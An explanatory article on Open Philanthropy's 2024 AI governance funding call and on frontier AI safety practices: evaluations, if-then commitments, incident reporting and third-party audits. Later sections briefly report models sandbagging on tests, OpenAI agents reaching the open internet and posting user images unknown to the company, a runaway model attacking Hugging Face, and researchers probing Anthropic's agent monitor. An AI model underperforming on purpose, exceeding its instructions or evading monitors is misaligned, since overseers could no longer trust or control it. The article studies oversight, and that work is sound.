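# Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding of research on safety practices for frontier AI companies

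## The funder, the 2024 call and what it asked for

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2024 it invited proposals for work on AI governance, meaning the laws, rules and institutions through which governments and companies steer AI development. The call covered six subject areas and stayed open until 25 January 2026. One area, "frontier company policy", concerned the safety practices of frontier AI companies, which are the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers and organisations could apply for money to design such practices or to find out whether they would work.

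### The funder and its donors

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its grant money and cover its running costs, according to its *Governance* page.

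Open Philanthropy describes itself as a "philanthropic advisor and funder", and for most grants it acts mainly as an advisor. Its staff find and investigate projects, then recommend them to another body, most often the Good Ventures Foundation, which awards the grant. In September 2023, for instance, Good Ventures gave $6 million to OpenMined on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures' *OpenMined — Software for AI Audits* records that the money was for software that lets outside researchers and auditors examine advanced AI systems while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property.

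Alexander Berger, the chief executive, writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that Open Philanthropy is separate from Good Ventures, the main client it advises, because it had always wanted to work with many donors. In 2024 donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed, which Coefficient Giving (2025) put at over $100 million. That figure covers every cause the organisation works on, from malaria to farm animals.

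Strong applications to the AI governance call might receive money from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists, and applicants stated whether Open Philanthropy could pass their materials on. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, each of these other donors gave far less to the field than Open Philanthropy did, most wanted only a narrow range of projects, and together they did not act on most of the recommendations they received. The footnote still estimates that their combined giving to the whole field would probably exceed $50 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy named no budget for the call itself.

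The same footnote puts all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from AI at probably under $200 million a year, against roughly $10 billion for climate in 2022, with a warning that the two figures may not be comparable. The AI estimate may have been a little low. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. With $50 million from the other donors, the total passes $200 million, unless the two counts overlap or some of the commitments ran over several years. Either way, one grantmaker probably directed most of the money in the field, so the subjects named in its public call had unusual influence.

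Coefficient Giving's commitments in those areas rose to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Dozens of philanthropists now hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams.

### The reason for the call

Open Philanthropy had supported work on AI safety and governance since 2015. Some of its earlier grants paid for training and advice for governments and companies (Open Philanthropy, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*). The 2024 call was the governance team's first request for proposals. Julian Hazell (2024) publicised it on 17 July in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is a discussion site for people trying to do good as effectively as they can.

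Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that AI could bring enormous benefits if governed well but could also "soon (e.g. in the next 15 years) cause catastrophic harm". It said this harm could come from people deliberately misusing advanced systems or from humans losing control of future systems that act on their own. The worst outcomes it listed included human extinction or permanent disempowerment, new weapons of mass destruction, and technological change fast enough to destabilise global institutions. It called these outcomes plausible and said the science was unsettled.

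Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* page preserves the links that the opening paragraph gave as evidence. The link for the danger of misuse led to an international scientific report on AI safety that the British government hosts. The link for "soon" led to an article on the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and the link for loss of control led to an essay on the same blog by Ajeya Cotra, a member of its staff. The case for urgency therefore relied more on the funder's own circle than the case for danger did, though it could still be right. Berger quotes Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, and by 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that many experts thought it might arrive within the next few years.

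The six areas were:

- Technical AI governance: tools and technical answers that make governance workable, such as model evaluations, controls on computing power and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- Policy development: proposals for government policy, detailed enough for policymakers to debate and carry out.
- Frontier company policy: safety practices for the companies that build the most capable models.
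- International AI governance: routes to broad multilateral agreement, and better coordination among the main states.
- Law: legal frameworks, questions of liability and antitrust, and the drafting of sound rules.
- Strategic analysis and threat modelling: research on how advanced AI might arrive, how quickly, and what could go wrong.

### What "frontier company policy" covered

Open Philanthropy defined the category as "developing and vetting policies and practices" that the companies "could volunteer or be required to implement" to reduce risks. It gave four examples: model evaluations, "red lines" and "if-then commitments" on scaling models, incident reporting protocols, and third-party audits.

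In the first phrase, "developing" covers writing down who does what, when, and on what evidence, since many proposals for AI companies are only slogans. "Vetting" covers testing an idea, including showing that it is a bad one. Open Philanthropy's list of research it hoped to fund included arguments that a current proposal would be "unfeasible or unwise". A study showing that third-party audits are useless would therefore have fit the category as well as a manual for conducting them.

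The category did not mention the further step of getting a company to adopt a practice, though Coefficient Giving later advertised for staff to lead a workstream with "implementation" in its name (*Program Officer / Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*).

The phrase "could volunteer or be required" covers practices that a company carries out under either a voluntary promise or a legal duty. Berger's review of 2024 lists "effective industry self-governance" alongside national policy among the work that the team supported. Self-governance means rules that companies write, apply and can change themselves, without legal compulsion. Whether funding it comes at the expense of regulation is disputed.

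A single practice can also move from one side of the phrase to the other. The clearest case is the safety framework, a published document that sets out a company's capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. Several companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months before the call opened, and four joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and METR's survey had begun to cover California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that new legislation increasingly builds the frameworks into reporting requirements. Work done on a voluntary framework in 2024 could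 therefore inform compliance with a law a year and a half later. The version of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* that carries the closing notice still describes the category in the original sentence.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. A red line on scaling is a point past which a company would not train a more capable model, at least until it had met some condition. In a separate call on evaluations, Coefficient Giving describes if-then commitments as agreements by developers to take specific actions if their systems reach certain capability thresholds. For example, a developer might pause training until safety measures are in place, or improve its security. These commitments work only if the evaluations detect that a threshold has been reached. An incident reporting protocol specifies what a company must report after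 something goes wrong, to whom and how fast. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard.

The sentence ends with three links to further examples, each labelled only "here". The call's list of suggested readings is a better guide because it gives titles, though it covered all six areas. Four of the readings bear directly on company practice: *Responsible Scaling Policies*, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* and *Frontier AI Regulation*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and "responsible scaling policy" is an early name for a safety framework.) *Frontier AI Regulation* concerns rules that a government would impose, so the reading list, like the category, covers both company practice and government rules. Open Philanthropy told applicants that familiarity with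 its outlook would probably help them, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

### Where the category ended

The areas overlapped. Evaluations appear under both technical AI governance and frontier company policy, and the word "required" implies government action, which falls under policy development. Projects can be sorted by what they would produce. A tool or measurement suggests technical AI governance, a procedure for a company to follow suggests frontier company policy, and a text for a legislature or agency to adopt suggests policy development.

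A template for incident reports, for example, is a form on which a company records that a model has caused harm or nearly done so, along with the circumstances and the response. It falls entirely under frontier company policy, and the form would be the same whether a company chose to adopt it or a regulator required it.

A bill that mandates such reports belongs under policy development. Most of its clauses would concern the state's role, such as which companies must report, which agency receives the reports and what happens to a company that doesn't file one. The bill also fits partly under the law area, which included help with legal drafting. But it also needs a schedule of what companies must report, which is the same thing as the template. A team that wrote both the bill and the schedule would therefore be working in both policy development and the template's area.

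A cryptographic method for audits is harder to categorize. Such a method might let a company prove mathematically that the model an auditor tested is the one its customers use, without handing over the weights. Audits are on the frontier company list, but the method is a tool, and technical AI governance included "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms". Under the rule above, the method belongs in technical AI governance. Only a procedure for when and how auditors should use it would count as frontier company policy. The 2023 OpenMined grant was similar in that it paid for software, not audit rules.

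Proposals on the method may at first have fit better under the funder's separate call on evaluations, which had a section on "verifiable model auditing". The governance call excluded proposals that better fit another of the funder's AI calls. In April 2025, after the evaluations call had closed, Open Philanthropy invited people with proposals of that kind to submit them to the governance call instead.

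The unclear boundaries between areas did applicants little harm, because one project could span several. They matter more to anyone who later counts grants by area. For example, the total for frontier company policy will depend on whether they count audit software under it.

Open Philanthropy was firmer about excluding governance work that wasn't likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. It judged scale by reference to transformative AI, which Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. A reporting protocol for biased hiring software would have been out of scope, however useful, while one for models that give real help to someone making a biological weapon would have been in scope.

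Open Philanthropy had a separate call for technical AI safety research, on making the models themselves trustworthy. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* counts 21 research areas in that call. Another programme funded graduate study and career changes. Open Philanthropy discouraged plans for new organisations with broad aims, but would consider a new organisation for one well-defined project. It was open to restricted grants for projects inside for-profit companies but expected to make few of them, for logistical reasons. Exceptional proposals that bore on catastrophic risk did not strictly have to fit any of the six areas.

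## How proposals were chosen and what was funded

In August 2024, applicants started by sending Open Philanthropy a short form called an expression of interest. Anyone in any country could send one at any time. Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants who already had a plan spend no more than an hour on the form.

### From a one-hour form to a grant

The form offered four types of proposal, and applicants could choose more than one:

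- Research projects: technical studies, policy reports, legal analysis or academic papers. Open Philanthropy preferred a lead researcher with a good record, working at or with an established institution.
- Training or mentorship programmes: fellowships, courses and workshops, either for people entering the field or for people in government and industry who need to understand it.
- General support: unrestricted money for an existing organisation. The standard was higher than for a single project, and the organisation's plans had to resemble what it had already done well.
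- Other projects: conferences, rewards for finding security flaws, websites that track companies' safety promises, and so on. Open Philanthropy expected these to succeed less often.

The think tank's project would count as research as long as it produced a template and a study of how well the template worked. If the researchers also wanted to run a public database of AI incidents, that part would be an "other project", which the call illustrated with such a database. They would also have been wise to let Open Philanthropy show their materials to other donors, since applicants who agreed were substantially more likely to get money.

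Open Philanthropy said it judged applications "holistically" and named six main criteria. At the short-form stage it looked mostly at three of them: theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which the work would make a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. For an incident report to do this, company staff have to notice a near miss, record it honestly and get the record to someone who can act on it before the same fault does worse damage. Track record covered past successes and other signs of promise. Strategic judgement meant making sensible decisions under uncertainty, being open about one's reasoning and paying attention to how much is at stake.

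Open Philanthropy aimed to answer most applicants within one week and all of them within three, usually without feedback. If the answer was yes, the researchers would write a full proposal, which was supposed to take two to six hours. The other three criteria (project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale) mattered more from then on.

Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to identify the serious risks rather than list everything that might go wrong. The researchers might say, for example, that company lawyers will discourage frank reports if a court can later demand them. Cost-effectiveness included the burden on other people, which here would be the time company staff spend filling in the form. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so the think tank's $300,000 a year is near the bottom of the range. Open Philanthropy might then renew the grant, possibly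 at a larger size, or top it up early if the project was clearly succeeding. There was no fixed maximum. Applicants who needed less than $200,000 a year were supposed to try other funders first, but could come back if those refused.

Open Philanthropy would reply a second time, again within three weeks, to say whether it wanted to investigate the grant. If it did, a staff member would work through the proposal and budget with the researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, which describes how the funder handles grants in general, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months, so a two-year project could take that long. The investigator asks, among other things, what the applicant would do with a smaller or larger grant. An investigator who likes the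 project then makes a written case for it to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within a week or two.

After Open Philanthropy's staff approve a grant, Good Ventures or another funding body must still carry out legal checks and make its own decision. Over 99.5 percent of the grants that reached this stage were paid, and most of the exceptions were grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone, so in practice the staff decide what is funded. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad.

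Across these stages, the think tank would put in roughly 25 hours of work and wait between three and nine months for its money. Afterwards, the investigator would probably check in about every six months. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports.

### The higher bar of October 2024

On 16 October 2024, three months after the launch, Open Philanthropy announced that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the call open and still read every submission, but it raised its standards for both short forms and full proposals. It said it would now reject some applications that it would previously have taken forward.

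If the think tank had applied in November and been rejected, its idea might have been poor, or it might have been decent but nobody was free to investigate it. The researchers could not have told which, because Open Philanthropy rarely gave feedback on the short form. Money was also limited, and Open Philanthropy had warned from the start, in its call for proposals, that it would not fund some proposals it liked.

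### The dispute over unscored judgement

Open Philanthropy published its criteria without saying how much each one counted. Jason Green-Lowe criticized this practice in 2025, after Open Philanthropy declined to fund the Center for AI Policy, the Washington advocacy group he led.

The rejection letter praised the group's thinking on policy but said its impact did not meet the especially high bar for organisations that lobby, which attract fewer donors, partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment. The letter also questioned the group's political skill and lobbying record. Green-Lowe complained that the letter contained no scores or benchmarks, and that he could match its reasons to at most three of the six published criteria. He found nothing in it about strategic judgement, risks or scale.

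Green-Lowe argues more broadly that if funders don't write down how much each criterion matters, their staff can become biased towards whatever appeals to them without noticing. Experience is unlikely to correct this, because a funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe gets hardly any feedback on which grants helped, whereas a malaria funder can watch infection rates fall. He also looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders and found almost nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation, where they might have learned more formal methods. He believes the result is a tilt towards research and away from political advocacy.

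Green-Lowe wanted funders to use scoring rubrics like the ones he had worked with for five years in awarding money for homelessness services. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had pledged, up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to two for raising their incomes. Where numbers weren't available, independent judges scored programmes against detailed descriptions of good performance, and the organisers averaged their ratings. He would let grantmakers overrule the total as long as they explained why in writing.

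One grantmaker objected to Green-Lowe that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If funders score advocacy groups by how many meetings they hold with Congress, the groups will book hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and can keep adding factors until the rubric reasonably approximates what the funder wants. He pointed out that restaurants know what is on the food inspector's checklist, and the easiest way to pass is still to clean the kitchen. He also thought that few applicants for a million-dollar grant would find it worthwhile to cheat on a careful five-page rubric.

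The restaurant comparison is limited because an incident-report template is several steps removed from preventing a catastrophe. A clean kitchen, by contrast, is most of what a food inspector wants, and an apartment is most of what a homeless person needs from a rehousing programme. A rubric could count the companies that adopt the template, but they might adopt it because it requires so little of them. Green-Lowe's own point about feedback adds to the problem, since nobody could check whether the rubric's scores measured anything useful.

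A more modest version of his proposal would avoid most of these problems. Investigators could use their own judgement to score each application on Open Philanthropy's existing six criteria, and record the scores before discussing them. This would give applicants no new metric to optimize for, and it would show whether one criterion, such as track record, was outweighing the rest. A single overall score would not show that. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder in the field, has its reviewers rate each application from minus five to plus five, but as Green-Lowe noted, that only turns an overall impression into a number.

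Green-Lowe shows that applicants could not see how the funder weighed its criteria, and he gives a plausible reason to worry about bias, but he doesn't demonstrate it. The letter gave a rejected applicant little information, and it doesn't show how the staff reached their decision. Coefficient Giving does describe written cases that senior staff review, though it mentions no scores. Green-Lowe offers no direct test of bias, such as giving the same applications to two sets of reviewers. He also had a stake in the matter, as his group had to stop work for lack of money. The group was a lobbying organisation, which faced a higher bar than a research project on company practices would have.

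### The closure in January 2026

When Coefficient Giving closed the call, it said it was excited about the applications it had funded and expected to give more to AI governance in 2026, but wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling important gaps. It said it would probably run more governance calls but didn't say when. The closing notice didn't include the number of applicants or grants.

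The head of its AI governance team explains this shift in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruiting post. In "passive grantmaking", the funder considers renewals and incoming applications. In "active grantmaking", it identifies a missing project, finds someone to lead it and persuades that person to take the money. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time, but the team head argues that it is necessary because funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

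That is consistent with the funder having been overwhelmed by strong applications in October 2024 if those applications were concentrated on a few subjects. Incident reporting seems to have been one of the neglected ones. The July 2024 call named it, and the recruiting post, written after the funder changed its name, still lists a better system for tracking and reporting incidents among the gaps. Some people may have applied to work on it, but more than a year after the call there were still not enough good projects to fill the gap.

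### What the money paid for

It is hard to tell which grants came from the call. Only some grant pages name the call behind a grant, and a grant on a suitable subject may have come through another route.

Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* records a grant of $443,732 over two years to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The grant was awarded in April 2025 through a request for proposals on "the responsible governance of AI", which fits the 2024 call. Matt Sheehan leads the research. The grant's stated purpose covers both frontier AI companies and the international governance of AI, so it belongs at least partly to the international area. It comes to about $222,000 a year, just above the usual minimum for a first grant, although Carnegie had already received money from the funder in 2022.

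A grant to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is closer in subject to frontier company policy, but its link to the call is uncertain. Open Philanthropy lists $615,000 over two years for research led by Daniel Kang on zero-knowledge proofs for outside evaluations of AI models. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, a company could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights, then answer each of the auditor's test questions with a proof that the fingerprinted model produced the answer. This stops the company from quietly substituting a safer model for the test, but it doesn't fix a poorly designed test.

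The Illinois listing does not mention a call for proposals. The money might have come through the governance call, but the project would have fit at least as well under Open Philanthropy's separate call on capability evaluations, which covered verifiable auditing and, according to the funder's newsletter, had a deadline of 1 April 2025. Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks* attributes another grant, $800,000 for Kang's work on measuring AI hacking ability, to a third call, on benchmarks.

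Other grants supported similar work. The OpenMined grant for audit software cannot have come from the call, because Good Ventures made it ten months before the call opened. Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 to the AI Standards Lab for work on AI standards and risk management frameworks, but doesn't name a call for that grant. Coefficient Giving is also one of the funders of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing frontier AI companies. This shows an interest in the practices named in the call, but not that AVERI applied through it.

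The largest sums went to institutions with much wider programmes. The University of Oxford received £4,251,555, or about $5.4 million, over four years. Open Philanthropy says the money is for creating a technical AI governance programme within the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so it is restricted rather than general support. The grant also fits the call's technical area better than its company area.

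The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, did receive general support, and repeatedly:

- $2,500,000 in October 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support 2024*.
- $400,000 over two years in November 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support November 2024*.
- $2,995,207 in two grants, which Open Philanthropy's grants table dates to February 2025.
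- $2,800,000 in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

These grants total about $8.7 million over nine months, nearly 20 times the Carnegie grant. They probably did not go through the one-hour form, since under the call, existing grantees were to contact the person who had handled their last grant. Some of the money presumably supported work on company practices. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists "responsible frontier AI practices" as a research topic, alongside the economic effects of AI, risks from frontier models, regulatory design and AI agent governance. People outside GovAI cannot tell how much of an unrestricted grant went to each topic.

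The funder publishes no breakdown by the call's six subject areas. Its grants table lists all of this work under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so any total for frontier company policy would be a guess. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* says that it publishes almost all of its grants but withholds some for safety or privacy, or because publicity would help a grantee's political opponents. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside guide to the field's funders, therefore counts only public grants for Coefficient Giving. Grants for work on a contested AI bill seem more likely to be withheld than grants for work on an incident-report template, so the public list may make research look like a larger share of the funding than it was.

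## How the named practices work

The practices that Open Philanthropy named in its 2024 call had broad expert support before anyone had worked out the details. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a GovAI survey on what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May 2023, 51 answered. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 percent disagreed. Ninety-eight percent agreed with testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the same share agreed with commissioning third-party audits of models. Reporting safety incidents scored 1.7, and pausing development after finding a dangerous capability scored 1.6.

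The survey results are not evidence that the practices work. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes and gave no reasons for their answers. About half of them worked at the companies, and the researchers say they probably favoured experts they already knew when choosing whom to survey. The researchers also suspect that abstract wording raised the scores. People can easily agree that a company should have its models audited when the statement doesn't specify who does the audit, what the auditors see or what happens if they find a problem.

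### Evaluations and if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a test gives a particular result. For example, a hypothetical company might promise not to release a model without strong safeguards if the model gives a person with basic biology training "substantial" help in making a dangerous pathogen.

The company's staff first work out what such a person would find hard to do alone, because tests of the easy steps reveal little. They then test a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can fail and would keep the tests from measuring the model's knowledge.

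Companies start with tests that take little effort, such as LAB-Bench, a set of questions on tasks like designing laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. If a model does badly, the company has some reason to think the danger is low. A good score is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy noted in its call on evaluations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had already matched or beaten humans in two of the five LAB-Bench categories it cited. Nobody took that as proof that the model could help build a weapon. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, so that a high score would be strong evidence of a dangerous ability.

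The closest thing to a direct test is a trial with people. For example, the company might recruit 80 novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills, giving half of them the model and the internet and the other half only the internet. If 14 of the 40 with the model succeed (35 percent), compared with 8 of the 40 without it (20 percent), the gain is 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 34.

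A company that wanted to release the model could report that it made no statistically significant difference, while a more cautious company could report that it couldn't rule out a gain of 34 points. Both statements would be true, and the word "substantial" is too vague to settle which one should count. The commitment needs a number and a burden of proof. For instance, the company could promise to treat the threshold as crossed unless the top of the interval is below 10 points. That would be demanding, because even if both groups succeeded exactly 20 percent of the time, the company would need about 125 people in each group to meet it.

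Under that rule, the invented company has crossed its threshold, so it takes the step it promised. It might add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, check who its customers are, and improve the security of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the filters. It then pays outsiders to try to get past the safeguards. Senior managers then decide whether to release the model, offer it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. The company publishes its results and reasons. A red line on scaling works the same way, except that the promised step is to stop training a more capable model.

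A low score on a dangerous-capability test may just mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model, and someone else may later get more out of it with better prompts, extra tools or further training. A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Coefficient Giving lists as an open question how easily someone could train a model to do worse on such a test without leaving signs of it. It also lists the more basic problem of how to set a measurable threshold for the ability to enable serious harm.

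Tests just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose causes arose much earlier in development than the final version. A commitment tied only to scores on pre-release tests would not have covered it.

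An if-then commitment also leaves the company to judge itself, which matters most when a result is close. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

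Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a figure so close to two can be described either way, and Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose the description. Outside researchers can help by writing thresholds that leave less room for interpretation and by running trials large enough to give a clear answer, though they can't do much if a company ignores that answer.

### Incident reporting

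Unlike an evaluation, which looks for problems in advance, an incident report records one that has already happened. The company has to decide beforehand what counts as an incident. Suppose a customer gets past the invented company's biology filter, receives a usable answer and does nothing with it. A definition that requires harm would leave this out, even though the filter still has a hole that a competitor's filter may share. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that near misses in aviation often give early warning of a later disaster.

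A definition of what to report can also be too broad. If a filter correctly stops thousands of suspicious requests a day and each one generates a report, the important reports will be hard to find. Reporting only safeguard failures, whether or not they caused harm, would be more useful. Each report would give the model version, what the user did, which safeguard failed, how bad the result could have been and what the company has done since.

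Who needs to know about a filter bypass, and how soon, depends on what they can do about it. The staff who maintain the filter should hear within hours, and competitors with similar filters should hear privately soon afterwards. The public should probably hear after the repair, because a description of a working bypass would show people how to use it. Regulators come somewhere in between. California's Senate Bill 53 gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, but 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

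Companies may report less than they should for several reasons, including not knowing that an incident happened. Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions came to light every week or two from late August 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It links to coverage of OpenAI agents that reached the open internet, and others that posted 53 user images there, without the company's knowledge.

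When a company does know about a fault, most of the harm from disclosing it falls on the company. Besides the legal risk, a frank report can lead to bad headlines, while much of the benefit goes to competitors, who learn about the fault without having to find it themselves. Employees may also fear that a report will count against them or their team. Aviation deals with these problems by making some reports mandatory, and Brundage and colleagues conclude from its record that a reporting system needs structural independence and protection from retaliation, neither of which a voluntary template provides.

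For the same reason, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A company with two reports a year may have few incidents or may be missing most of them. Researchers could test this with drills, staging 20 harmless failures at a consenting company and recording how many reached the right person and how long each took. They could also give the same written cases to staff at several companies and see whether they agreed on which to report. If the staff disagreed, totals from different companies would not be comparable.

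Outsiders can investigate incidents too. After a runaway OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, METR helped investigate and read thousands of logs, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Such an investigation depends on whether the company has kept the logs and is willing to share them.

### Third-party audits

In ordinary outside testing, a company gives a tester access to a model, and the tester reports how it behaved. An auditor checks the company as well. To check the biology threshold, a tester would ask the model dangerous questions, while an auditor would want the raw results of the trial with novices, the record of the release decision and interviews with the people who made that decision. The auditor would also check that customers are using the same model, with the same filters, that the company tested.

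Brundage and colleagues say that a full audit requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", and that this kind of auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage runs AVERI, an auditing institute that Coefficient Giving helps to fund.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
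|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, plus some internal information | Hidden systems, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, internal safety documents, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
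| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions as they happen, any relevant employee | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but mostly have to assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. Only the top level is meant for a company, or a country, that would exploit every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to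 mid-2026, and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The levels are useful because even a correct audit can mislead. An auditor might find that the public chatbot has excellent biology filters, but employees might be using a stronger model with no filters. Or the company might change a filter a week after the auditors leave. A reader who knows that the audit was at AAL-1 at least knows that it covered only one system for a few weeks.

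Limited access is the most obvious obstacle. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few have had more access. For an early review of an Anthropic risk report, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key staff. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning in a pilot that began in February 2026.

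With greater access, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This shows that outsiders can find faults the company has missed, but it doesn't measure how much safer the company became.

Auditors' independence is harder to arrange. If companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because they may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their financial auditors failed to stop large frauds. In some professions, a client that supplies 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees raises concern. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist auditor could easily depend on one for more than that. Many of the people qualified to do the work also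 own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and would let recent employees take part only in narrow technical roles.

These rules would shrink a pool of auditors that is already small. The paper proposes training academics and combining specialist groups with large professional firms. That would add people, but they would need time to learn how a frontier AI company might deceive an auditor or itself.

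### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work under these terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Сизов reports.

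The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

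METR's review resembles AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered only one question, not the whole company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

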